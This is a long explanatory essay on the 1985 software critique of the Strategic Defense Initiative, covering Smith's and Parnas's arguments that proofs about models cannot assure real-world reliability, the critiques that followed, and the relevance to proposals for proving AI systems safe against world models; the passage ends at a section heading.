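# The software critique of the Strategic Defense Initiative and the limits of proofs about world models

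## What the Strategic Defense Initiative asked of its software

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States government research programme that grew out of a speech by President Ronald Reagan in March 1983. It aimed to develop a defence that could destroy nuclear ballistic missiles in flight. Such a defence needed sensors, weapons and a very large body of software to connect them. This battle-management software would detect an attack, track the missiles and warheads, decide which weapon should fire at which target and judge whether each shot had worked. Computer scientists began to argue about this software in 1985.

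Brian Cantwell Smith and David Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), meaning grounds for confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw was acceptably low. Smith reasoned that a mathematical proof compares a program with a model of the world, not with the world itself. Parnas argued that people come to trust large programs through real use, which was impossible for this software before the war it was meant to fight. The dispute has outlasted SDI because some researchers now propose to certify artificial intelligence (AI) systems by proofs about models of their surroundings.

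### From the speech to the resignation

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He then ordered a technical study, which more than fifty scientists and engineers carried out under James C. Fletcher. An unclassified summary of the study, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), came out in April 1984. The study's fifth volume covered battle management, communications and data processing. Smith took his figure for the size of the software from that volume, and the government's computing panel used it as a starting point.

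The summary is hopeful in tone. It says that computers of the 1960s could not have run a layered defence, but that advances since then made the necessary facilities likely. Yet it also ranks the software as harder to develop than the hardware, and lists tools for writing battle-management software among the critical problems that would probably need ten to twenty years of research.

The programme promised less than the speech. A White House pamphlet of January 1985, which the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) quotes, described SDI as research that would let a future president and Congress decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. Later the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the office that ran the programme, planned to deploy a defence in three phases. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that Congress had requested,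 the first phase would make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out. The second would deny them the ability to destroy many strategic targets, and only the third would eliminate the threat. These goals make very different demands on software, because a defence meant to create doubt can fail fairly often and still do its job, while one meant to replace the threat of retaliation must almost never fail.

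In 1985 the SDIO appointed a nine-member panel on "computing in support of battle management" to propose a research programme. One member was Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and a consultant to the Office of Naval Research, who had helped to develop the battle computer program of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. He resigned on 28 June 1985, after the panel's first meeting, with a letter and seventeen pages of memoranda. Mohr (1985) reported the resignation in the *New York Times* two weeks later, in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. At the time, the SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years. Parnas told the newspaper that he did not object to weapons development in general. Commander James Offutt of the SDIO replied that current programming methods would probably not be reliable enough, but that SDI existed to find better ones.

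The rest of the panel continued as the Eastport Study Group. It met for seventeen days that summer and delivered its report, which thanked Parnas by name, in December. The group concluded that the software was feasible if the designers shaped the whole system around it. It agreed with Parnas about where the difficulty lay, calling battle management, together with command, control and communication, the "paramount strategic defense problem".

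### What the programs had to do, and how fast

The flight of an intercontinental missile has four phases. In the boost phase, which lasts only minutes, the engines burn and the missile is hot, large, fragile and easy to see. In that time the software would have to establish that an attack was under way, estimate its size and likely targets, and direct orbiting weapons at the rising missiles.

Those minutes matter because in the post-boost phase that follows, the missile releases a "bus", a small vehicle that sends its warheads off one by one on slightly different paths. The Eastport Study Group assumed about ten warheads to a bus and expected future buses to release decoys as well. The Fletcher team thought a future missile might deploy tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so that one hit during boost could leave the later layers with at least a hundred fewer objects to handle.

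Only a small share of the orbiting weapons can take part in that early shot. A weapon platform in low orbit with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if every missile rises from one place, about the same share of the platforms is near enough to fire. For a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, the share is about 10 per cent. The platforms within range change constantly as they circle the Earth, and the software has to keep track of them.

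Next is the midcourse phase, a coast through space that lasts 20 to 30 minutes. Here the programs would have to track every credible object from its release until its destruction or impact, tell warheads from decoys, and pass each track from one sensor to the next as the objects moved. In the terminal phase, the surviving objects re-enter the atmosphere. Air drag separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but ground-based interceptors may have as little as 40 seconds to use that information. Submarine-launched missiles can leave even less time because their midcourse phase may be extremely short or absent.

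The Department of Defense sorted the work of battle management into four tasks:

- situation monitoring, which filters the raw sensor data and keeps a file of every object that the system cannot readily dismiss as harmless;
- resource accounting, which keeps track of the sensors, weapons, computers and communication links and of the stations that carry them;
- resource allocation, which assigns sensors to sectors or targets, and weapons to targets, within rules of engagement;
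- reporting, which informs authorities outside the system so that they can judge the attacker's intent, decide on the release of weapons and anticipate damage.

Allocation is the most demanding of these. The software would have to repeat it after each significant change in the battle, each time predicting how the situation would develop and picking the course of action that did best on some measure, such as the number of targets destroyed.

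The attack might range from fewer than 100 missiles with a few hundred warheads to a simultaneous launch of more than 3,000 missiles with over 30,000 warheads. The Fletcher team wanted several layers of defence against the larger threat. Three layers that each let through 10 per cent of the warheads reaching them would together let through 0.1 per cent, or 30 out of 30,000. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which would not be true if all three shared a software fault. The summary does propose making each layer semi-autonomous, with its own processing, sensors and weapons, although data would still pass from one layer to the next.

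The system also had to meet demands outside battle. Its computers had to run for ten years without maintenance, withstand radiation and lose performance gradually when parts failed. The whole system had to keep adapting to new technology and changes in the Soviet threat without leaving service, which the Eastport Study Group considered perhaps the most fundamental requirement.

Other software of the period had to meet deadlines or survive faults, so it is fair to ask what made this case special. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, an article for teachers of computing ethics, compared SDI with chess programs, telephone switching, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. He used six properties that complicate design and testing:

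- deadlines in real time;
- raw sensor data that the program must turn into a description of objects;
- imaging conditions that nobody controls;
- an intelligent adversary with a motive to fool the system;
- starting conditions of that adversary's choosing;
- coordination among computers in different places.

Only SDI has all six. The fighter jet comes closest, with four in full and one in part. The chess program has only one, an adversary.

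The Fletcher summary describes software on the "order of 10 million lines of code". *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives "at least 10,000,000 lines", citing the fifth volume of the Fletcher study. Both figures are rough estimates for a system that nobody had yet designed, and the fifth volume itself warned readers not to take its architecture as a design manual. Bowyer notes that Parnas explicitly said his argument did not depend on the number.

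### Program, specification and proof

Program verification, a branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct, was a possible mathematical basis for trusting such a system. By 1985 the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it over ten years. Verification involves a program, a specification and a proof. The program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must achieve, but not how. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification might require one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program would give the turns, street by street. The proof shows that anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

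A specification often has two halves. The precondition says what must be true before the program starts, and the postcondition says what must be true when it stops. Smith's own example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B. A simple version tries one candidate after another (the sign := gives the name on the left the value on the right):

```
Precondition:   C is a positive whole number
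    A := 1
    while A does not divide C exactly:
        A := A + 1
    B := C / A
Postcondition:  A and B are whole numbers, and A × B = C
```

The loop stops only when A divides C exactly, so the last line makes B a whole number and A × B equals C. The loop must eventually stop, because A rises by one on each pass and C divides itself. This proof holds for every positive whole number C. Testing could not show this, because each test covers only one value of C and there are infinitely many.

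Someone who runs the program on 14, hoping for 2 and 7, gets 1 and 14. The program tries 1 first, and 1 divides every whole number, so it always returns 1 and C. The proof is correct, but the person who wrote the specification forgot to exclude 1 as a factor.

Suppose the postcondition also requires that neither A nor B be 1, and the program starts its search at 2. Given 14, it returns 2 and 7. Given 7, it returns 7 and 1, which breaks the new rule, and given 1 it never stops. The precondition therefore has to exclude 1 and all prime numbers, the inputs on which the program fails. With that change, the program can again be proved correct. The specification is still looser than it looks, since, as Smith points out, another program could return −1 and −14 for 14 and satisfy it.

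The proof shows that every run that begins with the precondition true ends with the postcondition true. It doesn't show that the two conditions express what anyone wanted, or that the precondition will hold when the program is used. Smith still saw some value in writing proofs, because it forces people to spell out their assumptions, and they often find errors in the process.

Verification of this kind began with a few papers in the 1960s. By Smith's account, it had reached programs of up to several hundred lines by 1985, while SDI would need software at least four orders of magnitude longer. He warned that length is a poor measure of complexity, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A more basic obstacle was that proof needs a specification, and the Eastport Study Group found that the military requirements for a strategic defence, which had no clear precedent, did not yet exist. For battle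 management, the precondition would have to cover whatever an attacker might launch and whatever the sensors might detect during its flight.

The factoring program avoids this difficulty because arithmetic contains nothing that the program's author failed to list. Smith mentions some practical settings that come close, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. He calls them "systematic domains", a term he borrows from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In an open environment, nobody can list all the relevant objects, people and events in advance. A nuclear attack by an inventive enemy is an open environment, and so are most of the places where people would like AI systems to act.

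In AI, a world model is a mathematical description used to predict how an environment will respond to an AI system's actions. SDI's allocation software would have needed something very similar to predict the course of a battle and choose among possible responses. When researchers today propose to prove an AI system safe relative to a world model, the model plays the role that assumptions about missiles, decoys and sensors would have played in a proof about SDI.

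## Smith's argument: a proof compares a program with a model, not with the world

Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford University, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The symposium was part of a congress that the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War opened in Budapest on 28 June 1985, the day Parnas resigned. The paper contains almost no mathematics. Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if somebody proved all the programs in the new warning and launch systems correct, and answered that they could not.

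### From representations to actions

His argument has six steps:

1. A computer works by manipulating representations, meaning the descriptions of facts and data that it holds.
2. Every representation presupposes a model, which divides the world into certain kinds of object and property.
3. Every model leaves things out.
4. A computer's actions take place in the whole world, including whatever the model leaves out.
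5. A proof of correctness covers only the relation between the program and the model.
6. No theory covers the relation between the model and the world.

Smith concluded that a proof cannot, by itself, assure anyone that a computer will do what people intend.

Traffic lights illustrate the middle steps of the argument. Their programs rely on a model of traffic that includes how long a vehicle takes to cross a junction and how much metal it contains, since metal detectors under the road trigger the signal change. Even if the program has no errors, the lights can work badly for vehicles that don't fit the model. Cyclists often have trouble with such lights because bicycles contain too little metal. Smith once saw a tractor stranded halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got its green light, because the model was based on faster vehicles.

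Smith accepted that designers have to leave things out. A program that administers a drug must take account of the patient's weight but can ignore the patient's taste in music, and a designer who tried to include everything would never finish. He thought that people, too, can only reason by ignoring most of what is in front of them. But when a program acts, it affects the actual patient, or the actual tractor at a traffic light, including whatever the designer left out.

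Smith drew a diagram of three boxes in a row, with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. A written description or even a thought could take the computer's place. The model, which he compared to a pair of glasses, is the world as the program's terms present it, and this may differ from the world as it is. One relation connects the computer to the model, and another connects the model to the world.

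Logicians have a precise theory of the left-hand relation, called model theory. Despite its name, it covers how sentences and programs correspond to a model, not how well the model fits the world. Program verification grew out of this tradition. Smith said there was no theory of the right-hand relation "at this point in intellectual history". One reason he gave was that logicians had developed their formal methods for mathematics and physics, and in mathematics the gap between a model and what it stands for hardly arises, because the objects of study are already abstract structures. The other was that researchers disagreed about what such a theory would look like, and even about whether it could be formal.

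A proof of correctness compares two descriptions of much the same kind, because the programmer writes both the program and the specification in the model's terms. Smith said such a proof establishes relative consistency, and he wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness". When an attempted proof fails, there is no more reason to blame the program than the specification, since a long specification has bugs too. In practice people adjust both until the two agree, but both can still contain the same mistake about the world.

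The behaviour of a system's human operators is hard to specify, so designers are tempted to define what the system must do relative to whatever its operators do. Smith pointed out that this shifts the specification towards the machine's internal behaviour. The designers may end up proving that the machine will raise the voltage on a certain line when it should, but everyone cares about whether it launches a missile only if the attack is real.

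### A missing clause and an endless list

The factoring program returned 1 and 14 even though its proof was valid, because the specification did not match what its author intended. This mismatch did not involve the outside world. Running the program once reveals such a mistake, and adding a clause to the specification fixes it. The author may have to add several clauses but can hope to finish, because everything relevant to the task belongs to arithmetic.

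Smith's other example is a buyer who wants a contract for a refrigerator so precise that any object that meets it will do. The first draft requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. The buyer would still be unhappy with some objects that could meet these requirements, such as a chilled plastic bag, a machine that weighs more than a ton, or one that flings out projectiles when somebody opens the door.

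The same contract is also too strict. The temperature will leave the permitted range if a customer unplugs the refrigerator or puts a working toaster inside it. Other customers may try to run it upside down, in outer space or while spinning it at 10,000 revolutions per minute. Nobody would blame the refrigerator for failing in these cases, but to exclude them the contract would have to define proper use, and so describe the kitchen and the customer as well as the appliance.

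Ordinary contracts don't need such definitions because the writer and reader share common sense. Programs in 1985 had no common sense, so their designers had to put into the model everything it would have supplied. Unlike the factoring specification, the refrigerator contract has no obvious point at which it is complete, because its writer relies on assumptions that nobody could state in full.

### The moon over Thule

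Smith's main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up its own signals, reflected by the rising moon. In Smith's telling, the officers who conferred about the alarm relied on common sense. They considered that the system was new, that international tension was not especially high and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a book by Edmund Berkeley, who relied on newspaper reports of December 1960.

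Air Force historians confirm the date and the cause. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System written for the Air Defense Command, the station had been in initial operation for only a few days. The Thule radars sent out two fans of pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and the moon entered the lower fan and then, twenty minutes later, the upper one. At the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the alarm rose to level five, the highest at the time. The staff treated it as false because they received no predictions of where the missiles would land.

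In *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree on nearly everything, but they mention echoes in only one fan and add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also dismissed the alarm. Neither history mentions Khrushchev. Both give a more technical reason than Smith's for dismissing the alarm, which is that the system's output was incomplete. They may make the night sound calmer than it was. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others a "sense of panic". In every version, though, it was people who decided not to believe the alarm.

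Ray's history contains better support for Smith's argument than Smith's own paper does. In its requirement of November 1957, the Air Force asked for a network that would aim for 100 per cent reliability and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The planners had therefore considered natural causes, but their list, as Ray summarises it, does not include the moon. Perhaps nobody thought of it because the search radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles and the moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away. A program proved to reject meteors and atmospheric phenomena would have satisfied that part of the requirement, and could still have raised a false alarm because of the moon.

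More omissions appeared over the next few months. Vehicles near the reflectors and signal generators that crews used during receiver maintenance produced false reports. Then satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans. Engineers dealt with each cause after it appeared. The moon problem took them a few weeks, by Wright's account, and they installed the fix for satellites in July 1961.

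This history can also be read more hopefully than Smith reads it. Because of budget limits, Thule had opened without the tracking radar that was supposed to reduce false alarms, and construction of one began only that October. Ray does not say whether the radar would have recognised the moon. Still, the station was unfinished, its mistakes did no damage, and its engineers had time to keep improving the model. The engineers of a missile defence would not have time to correct its mistakes during its first battle.

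### What a simulation can test

Smith knew that people usually trust a program because it has worked tolerably well for a long time where they need it, not because it has been proved correct. They also expect some failures. He regarded a proof as "at best added insurance" on top of that experience. Nobody could have such experience with SDI before a war, a point Parnas made central to his own case.

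The obvious substitute is a simulated attack, but Smith objected that this tests only the left-hand side of his diagram, because a simulation is itself defined in terms of a model. Its designers decide what properties the missiles have and what else is in the sky. If they share the programmers' mistaken beliefs, the program will pass the test.

Radomes' *BMEWS*, a page on a radar-history website, describes the October moonrise at Thule as the one exception among "countless simulations" on the NORAD display. This is probably an overstatement, since Ray's history includes other false alarms. But a simulated attack containing only missiles could not have revealed a mistake about the moon, however often the staff repeated it.

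Smith's claim holds strictly only when the simulation and the program share a model. If a separate team builds the simulation, it might include the moon when the programmers had forgotten it, and the disagreement between the two models would reveal the omission. Engineers can also test a program on recordings from a real radar, which will contain echoes that nobody chose to include. Neither method can reveal something that every team has overlooked and no recording contains, and there are no recordings of a massive nuclear attack.

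Smith acknowledged that action can correct a model. An industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use its force sensors to find out whether the wheel was where the model placed it. But he said that to learn this way, a system must be able to sense the result, judge it and revise the model, and must have "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures". A system that decides within seconds whether to launch does not have time to recover from its mistakes.

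Smith thought that decisions people made in a few seconds deserved as much distrust as a computer's, and he did not claim that people reason without models. His one practical suggestion was that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. Others proposed building responsibility and moral judgement into the computers. Smith did not rule this out, but he judged the artificial intelligence of 1985 to be about as close to it as mosquitoes are to flying to the moon.

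### Does leaving something out make a model wrong?

The six steps establish that a proof about a program does not, on its own, guarantee anything about the world. Smith sometimes wrote as if they established more. He said that every act of analysis does "a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". But ignoring the patient's taste in music does not make the drug program worse. Smith was more careful about Thule. He said that all models fail to match the world in countless ways, and that the one at Thule failed "in a crucial and relevant way". A partial model is therefore still adequate if it matches the parts of the world that matter for the purpose. Finding out whether it does requires evidence that a proof about the program cannot supply.

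Ladkin (1996) objected in *Limiting Program Verification* that Smith had confused two meanings of "model". One is a facsimile, such as a one-tenth-scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel, which is a separate object and differs from the real aircraft in some properties, such as length and material. The other is an abstraction, such as the number five when somebody counts the oranges in a bowl. Saying that the bowl holds five oranges leaves out their other properties, but the statement is still true and distorts nothing.

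Ladkin is right that a statement can leave things out and still be true. "A missile that crosses the fan returns an echo" is true even though it doesn't mention the moon. But a warning program has to infer the missile from the echo, and that inference is safe only if nothing else returns a similar echo. Leaving out the moon therefore makes the inference unsound. Programs that must act on what they detect generally need to assume that their list of possible causes is complete, or near enough. Smith's worry is best understood as a worry about this assumption, which a programmer can prove in arithmetic but not in an open environment.

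Ladkin's other main objection comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. On a common reading of John Locke, people perceive only ideas in their own minds, never the objects themselves. Berkeley replied that nobody could then tell whether the idea of a cup resembled the cup. Ladkin applied this to programmers. If they had access only to their models, they could not tell a good model from a bad one, or even know what a model represented. Since they plainly can do these things, at least sometimes, they must have some access to the world itself, so nothing rules out writing some specifications directly about the world, without a model in between.

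This seems decisive against the view that the right-hand side of the diagram is beyond knowledge. But Smith had said only that no theory of it existed, which Ladkin himself recognised as a weaker claim. The access that Ladkin had in mind also depends on observation, since someone has to compare the real aircraft with the scale model and find that air flows over them in the same way. Such comparisons can provide excellent evidence, but they are not a proof, and the evidence covers only what somebody has compared.

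Ladkin also showed that some systems permit complete proofs. A program that calculates the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers has a purely mathematical requirement, so the physical machine is the only part of the world left to account for. Ladkin dealt with the machine by weakening the statement to be proved. If P is the condition that the system must meet when its hardware works, the designers prove "P, or the hardware has failed". Similarly, for human operators, they prove that the system will satisfy its conditions if the operator behaves as specified. Both statements can be fully rigorous.

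They become rigorous because the uncertain part moves into a condition. Suppose that a proof establishes a result R whenever a set of assumptions A holds. Then R can fail only when A fails, so

```
probability that R fails  ≤  probability that A fails
```

A proof is very useful if engineers have reason to put the right-hand figure at one in a million, but if nobody can estimate that figure, nobody can use the proof to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Ladkin admitted that it may be tricky to guarantee that operators behave as specified, and that no comparable method exists for mistaken requirements. He named the drug dispenser and the missile-warning system as cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system matches its users' intentions. His reply therefore refutes the claim that verification can never show that a system does what people want, but it does not weaken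 the case against SDI.

### The machine and its surroundings

The philosopher James Fetzer reached a harsher conclusion than Smith by a different route. His 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea" provoked such a quarrel among computer scientists that the logician Jon Barwise explained it to mathematicians the following year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. According to Barwise, Fetzer started from the fact that a computer is a physical object. People can know how physical objects behave only through experience, which never gives certainty. A proof about an abstract algorithm therefore cannot guarantee how a program will perform on an actual machine, and Fetzer thought that people had much to lose by pretending otherwise.

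Fetzer's gap lies inside the left-hand box of Smith's diagram, between the program as text and the circuits that run it. It is much easier to narrow than Smith's gap between the model and the world. Some of Fetzer's critics replied that a physical AND gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, behaves so much like the corresponding logical function that the difference hardly matters. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal asked to put the dispute in perspective, said that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are not possible.

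Barwise thought that Fetzer had discovered a feature of all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model holds of the world if the model fits the world, and there is usually no way to prove that it fits. He called treating the model as the thing itself the Fallacy of Identification. But people can have grounds for trusting a model without such a proof. Sometimes they can explain why it fits, as with a machine that they built and understand. More often they trust it because its predictions have come true. The models of computers that verifiers use are better supported than most in both ways, so Barwise saw no reason to share Fetzer's pessimism about proofs of programs.

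In 2025 the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson gave Fetzer a similar answer. Newton's laws, as Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, observed, are accurate enough to land people on the moon, though they cannot explain how an electron behaves. No model is certain to go on working tomorrow, and science manages all the same. In his view Fetzer's argument has force only against someone who thinks that a proof makes testing unnecessary, which is not how developers of verified software behave. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose functions all have proofs. Its developers still test:

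- code that the proofs take for granted;
- versions of the system that the proofs do not cover;
- whether the interface is the one that people intended;
- speed and other matters of timing;
- how the system works together with other software.

Checking the interface is a way to find the factoring mistake, in which a specification misses the intention. Testing the code that the proofs take for granted is a way to find a false assumption. Paulson's answer therefore fills the gap Smith described with evidence other than proof. This is a good answer for an operating system, because developers can run it on a real machine whenever they like, but it does not transfer to a system that must work in a nuclear war. Paulson also reported evidence suggesting that bugs do not turn up in verified code, but this concerns the program's side of the diagram, which Smith was willing to grant.

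An approximate model is also more dangerous in software than in physics. Barwise noted that if axioms are close to the truth, the conclusions will be too, provided that the world is "continuous enough". Bridge builders can often rely on this, but programmers cannot, because a tiny difference in the input may switch a program to entirely different behaviour. To explain why a short trial of a program reveals so little, Paulson compared the program to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The comparison applies equally to a model that matches the world in nearly every respect. At Thule, a single object missing from the model was enough to send the alarm to its highest level.

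Barwise came close to Smith's position when he considered the computer's surroundings. He distinguished the correctness of a program, which implements a given algorithm, from the correctness of a computer system, which has to accomplish something in the world. Proving a system correct would require a reliable model of its environment and its users, including what the users believe, what they want and how well they can handle a mouse. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Many faults in finished software arise from situations or uses that nobody had foreseen, rather than from programming errors.

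Barwise named air traffic control and SDI as the applications where this mattered most. He warned that people can revise the model and try again after an ordinary failure, but that nobody might be left to do so after a failure of SDI. His agreement with Smith is not independent support, since he cited Smith's paper and thanked him for years of conversation on the subject. Ladkin's concession about requirements is stronger support, because he made it while rejecting nearly everything else Smith had said.

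## Parnas's argument: software earns trust in use

Parnas reached the same verdict on SDI as Smith, but without any theory of models. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, which he sent to the SDIO with his resignation and published that year under the title *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He had researched software engineering for more than twenty years, including over eight on programs for military aircraft. He kept politics out of the essays and argued mainly that people come to trust a large program by using it, finding out where it fails and repairing it.

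### Why software surprises its makers

Engineers traditionally have two ways to make sure that a product will behave as expected. If its behaviour varies smoothly, like that of a simple amplifier, a small change in the input always produces a correspondingly small change in the output. Once engineers have checked that every part stays within its normal range, they can calculate what will happen between the tested points. If the product has only a few possible states, they can test them all.

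Neither way works for software, because its behaviour does not vary smoothly and it has too many states to test. Forty on-off variables have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the computer scientist John Shore's calculation that testing every possible addition of two eight-digit numbers on a pocket calculator, at one test per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

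Computer hardware also has vast numbers of states, yet it rarely has serious design errors. Parnas attributed this to its repetitive structure. A memory chip with forty identical cells can have as many states as a program with forty variables, but its designers can test one cell completely and then copy it. Design errors in hardware usually occur in the parts that don't repeat. Programmers rarely need to write the same code forty times, so nearly every part of a large program is different.

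Parnas acknowledged that it helps to divide software into small modules that can each be analysed completely, and to use logic in place of continuous mathematics. But the modules interact in more ways than anyone can keep in mind, and in 1985 the logical expressions that described a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

Parnas thought the usual way of writing programs made things worse. Students learned to "think like a computer", writing down what the machine should do first, then what it should do next. Once a program contains branches and loops, its author has to remember every route by which the machine could reach each point. When several computers run at once, there is no longer a single sequence to think through. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle launch that failed to start because of an unlucky combination of sequences. The Office of Technology Assessment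 describes what seems to be the same incident. Four identical computers voted on the critical flight calculations, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup to make the software more tolerant of faults. Twenty minutes before lift-off, the backup could not synchronise with the other four, which delayed the launch by a day.

A system with discrete states can still be reliable. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's 1990 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports a reply by the engineer Yale Lubkin. He argued that the brain is a discrete-state system too, and that such systems work well at least on the scale of an inchworm, which feels for the edges of its safe ground and then moves quickly within them. But the inchworm finds its safe ground by trying it, and Parnas thought programs become reliable in the same way.

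According to Adams, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that engineers could build reliable software if they knew all the requirements and could control and predict the software's behaviour. He thought that the telephone network met these conditions and that SDI did not.

### Six characteristics of the battle-management system

Parnas based his case against SDI on six characteristics of its battle-management software, and he drew a consequence from each:

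1. Nobody can be certain before the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys will behave in flight. Programmers have to make assumptions about this to decide how the software should recognise a target, how often it should sample the sensors and how it should filter out noise. If they lack this knowledge, or if the enemy can change the missiles on the day, the software is likely to contain subtle but fatal errors.
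2. Nobody can predict which sensors, weapons, computers and communication channels will still work, because the enemy may attack or jam them. The software would have to keep going as parts of the system failed, and Parnas had seen this succeed only under conditions that SDI did not meet.
3. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before it is needed. No knowledgeable person would therefore have much faith in it.
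4. The war will be too short for people to intervene much, and programmers will have no chance to correct the software. It will miss the repairs that make other programs reliable.
5. The calculations have absolute deadlines, but the amount of calculation depends on how many targets appear and what they are like. Programmers often meet such deadlines by working out a schedule for the worst case in advance. Here nobody can say what the worst case is.
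6. The system has to join many sensors and weapons, most of which need large programs of their own. Different teams will modify these programs independently for many years after deployment. Software becomes harder to build as it grows and as the number of separately changing parts and interfaces increases.

Joining many parts can cause trouble in a system that otherwise works. The Worldwide Military Command and Control System, an existing military network, passed messages satisfactorily in routine operation, but Adams reports that its performance fell sharply during an exercise when more regional centres joined.

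Parnas listed four conditions under which software had survived partial failures. Its designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the components failed rarely and independently of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions. Adding spare components would have been expensive in space and would not have solved the problem. An identical new part will work in place of a worn one, but an identical copy of a program contains the same error and fails on the same input. Parnas told the senators that duplication helps when components fail independently, but not when the design is flawed.

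Several of these difficulties arise because the enemy decides what the software will face. Parnas comes closest to Smith on this point, since programmers have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and cannot check those assumptions by proving something about the program.

### No rehearsal and no time for repairs

Parnas's central point is that SDI's software would have had neither realistic tests nor a long period of service with time for repairs. Most software improves because people run it, it fails, and programmers find the cause and change the program. Realistic tests let programmers correct some faults before a failure can do serious harm, and a long period of service lets them correct the rest afterwards.

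Parnas knew from military aircraft how software was normally tested. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flights that closely approximated battle. Even after this testing, bugs appeared in combat. He wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions.

Such tests are expensive, so even ordinary military software gets only a few. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, flight tests of the software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft cost about $300,000. Testers of SAFEGUARD, an American missile defence system of the 1970s, fired one or two missiles at a time towards a test version in the Pacific, whereas SDI might have had to deal with thousands at once.

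Smith had already objected that a simulation shares its designers' beliefs about the world. The Office added that a simulation of nuclear war would be hard to validate. Engineers normally validate a simulation by checking whether its predictions come true, but they would have had no war against which to check predictions about the effect of many nuclear explosions on the sensors or the enemy's choice of countermeasures. Repeated failures in a simulation would have shown that the software was undependable. Successes would have provided some confidence, but nobody could have measured how much. The Office pointed out that nobody would license a pilot who had trained only in a flight simulator.

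Telephone engineers had found the same thing with equipment they could test far more thoroughly. Designers and maintainers of AT&T's switching systems wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the network, despite rigorous tests. At that stage, its software had roughly one error per thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines would enter service with about ten thousand errors.

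A telephone company can correct such errors while it reroutes the calls. Parnas described the armed forces doing the equivalent. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and in Vietnam people wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that housed the computers. He thought software became reliable only through such changes. He expected the war in which SDI would be used to last between 30 and 90 minutes, which would leave no time to make them.

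Repairs have a cost of their own, because a programmer who removes one error may introduce another. Adams reports estimates that this happens in between 5 and 50 per cent of repairs. If a program starts with N errors and each repair adds r new ones on average, the total number of repairs is

```
N + rN + r²N + ...  =  N / (1 − r)     (for r below 1)
```

With ten thousand errors, this comes to about 10,500 repairs if r is 0.05 and 20,000 if r is 0.5. If r reaches 1, the repairs never end. The Office of Technology Assessment described complex systems that reached this stage after years of changes, and their owners had to rewrite the software. The Navy's Naval Tactical Data System, first built in the early 1960s, went through at least five major rewrites.

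Even a successful trial would not have permanently settled whether the software could be trusted. The software would have had to change whenever the Soviet Union introduced a new weapon or countermeasure, and each changed version would have had to pass its tests again. The Soviet Union would therefore have partly controlled how often the software had to be changed and retested.

Parnas summed up his view in a 1987 letter that the Office quotes: "Software systems become trustworthy after real use, not before." Taken literally, this is too strong, because a new program can deserve some trust before it is used if similar programs have worked. For example, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) uses programs of 50,000 to 125,000 lines to calculate which way an unmanned spacecraft is pointing. Each program must be ready before the launch and work when needed. Its developers have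 good reason to expect that it will, because they adapt it from earlier programs that did the same job successfully.

Parnas wrote that people need broad experience with similar systems to design reliable software. For the last stage of a missile's flight, SDI's designers could have drawn on systems dating back to the anti-aircraft gun directors of the Second World War. But nobody had any experience of defence in the boost and post-boost phases, or much in early midcourse. Designers would therefore have had the least experience to draw on for the software that had the first chance to thin out an attack.

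### Proof, artificial intelligence and automatic programming

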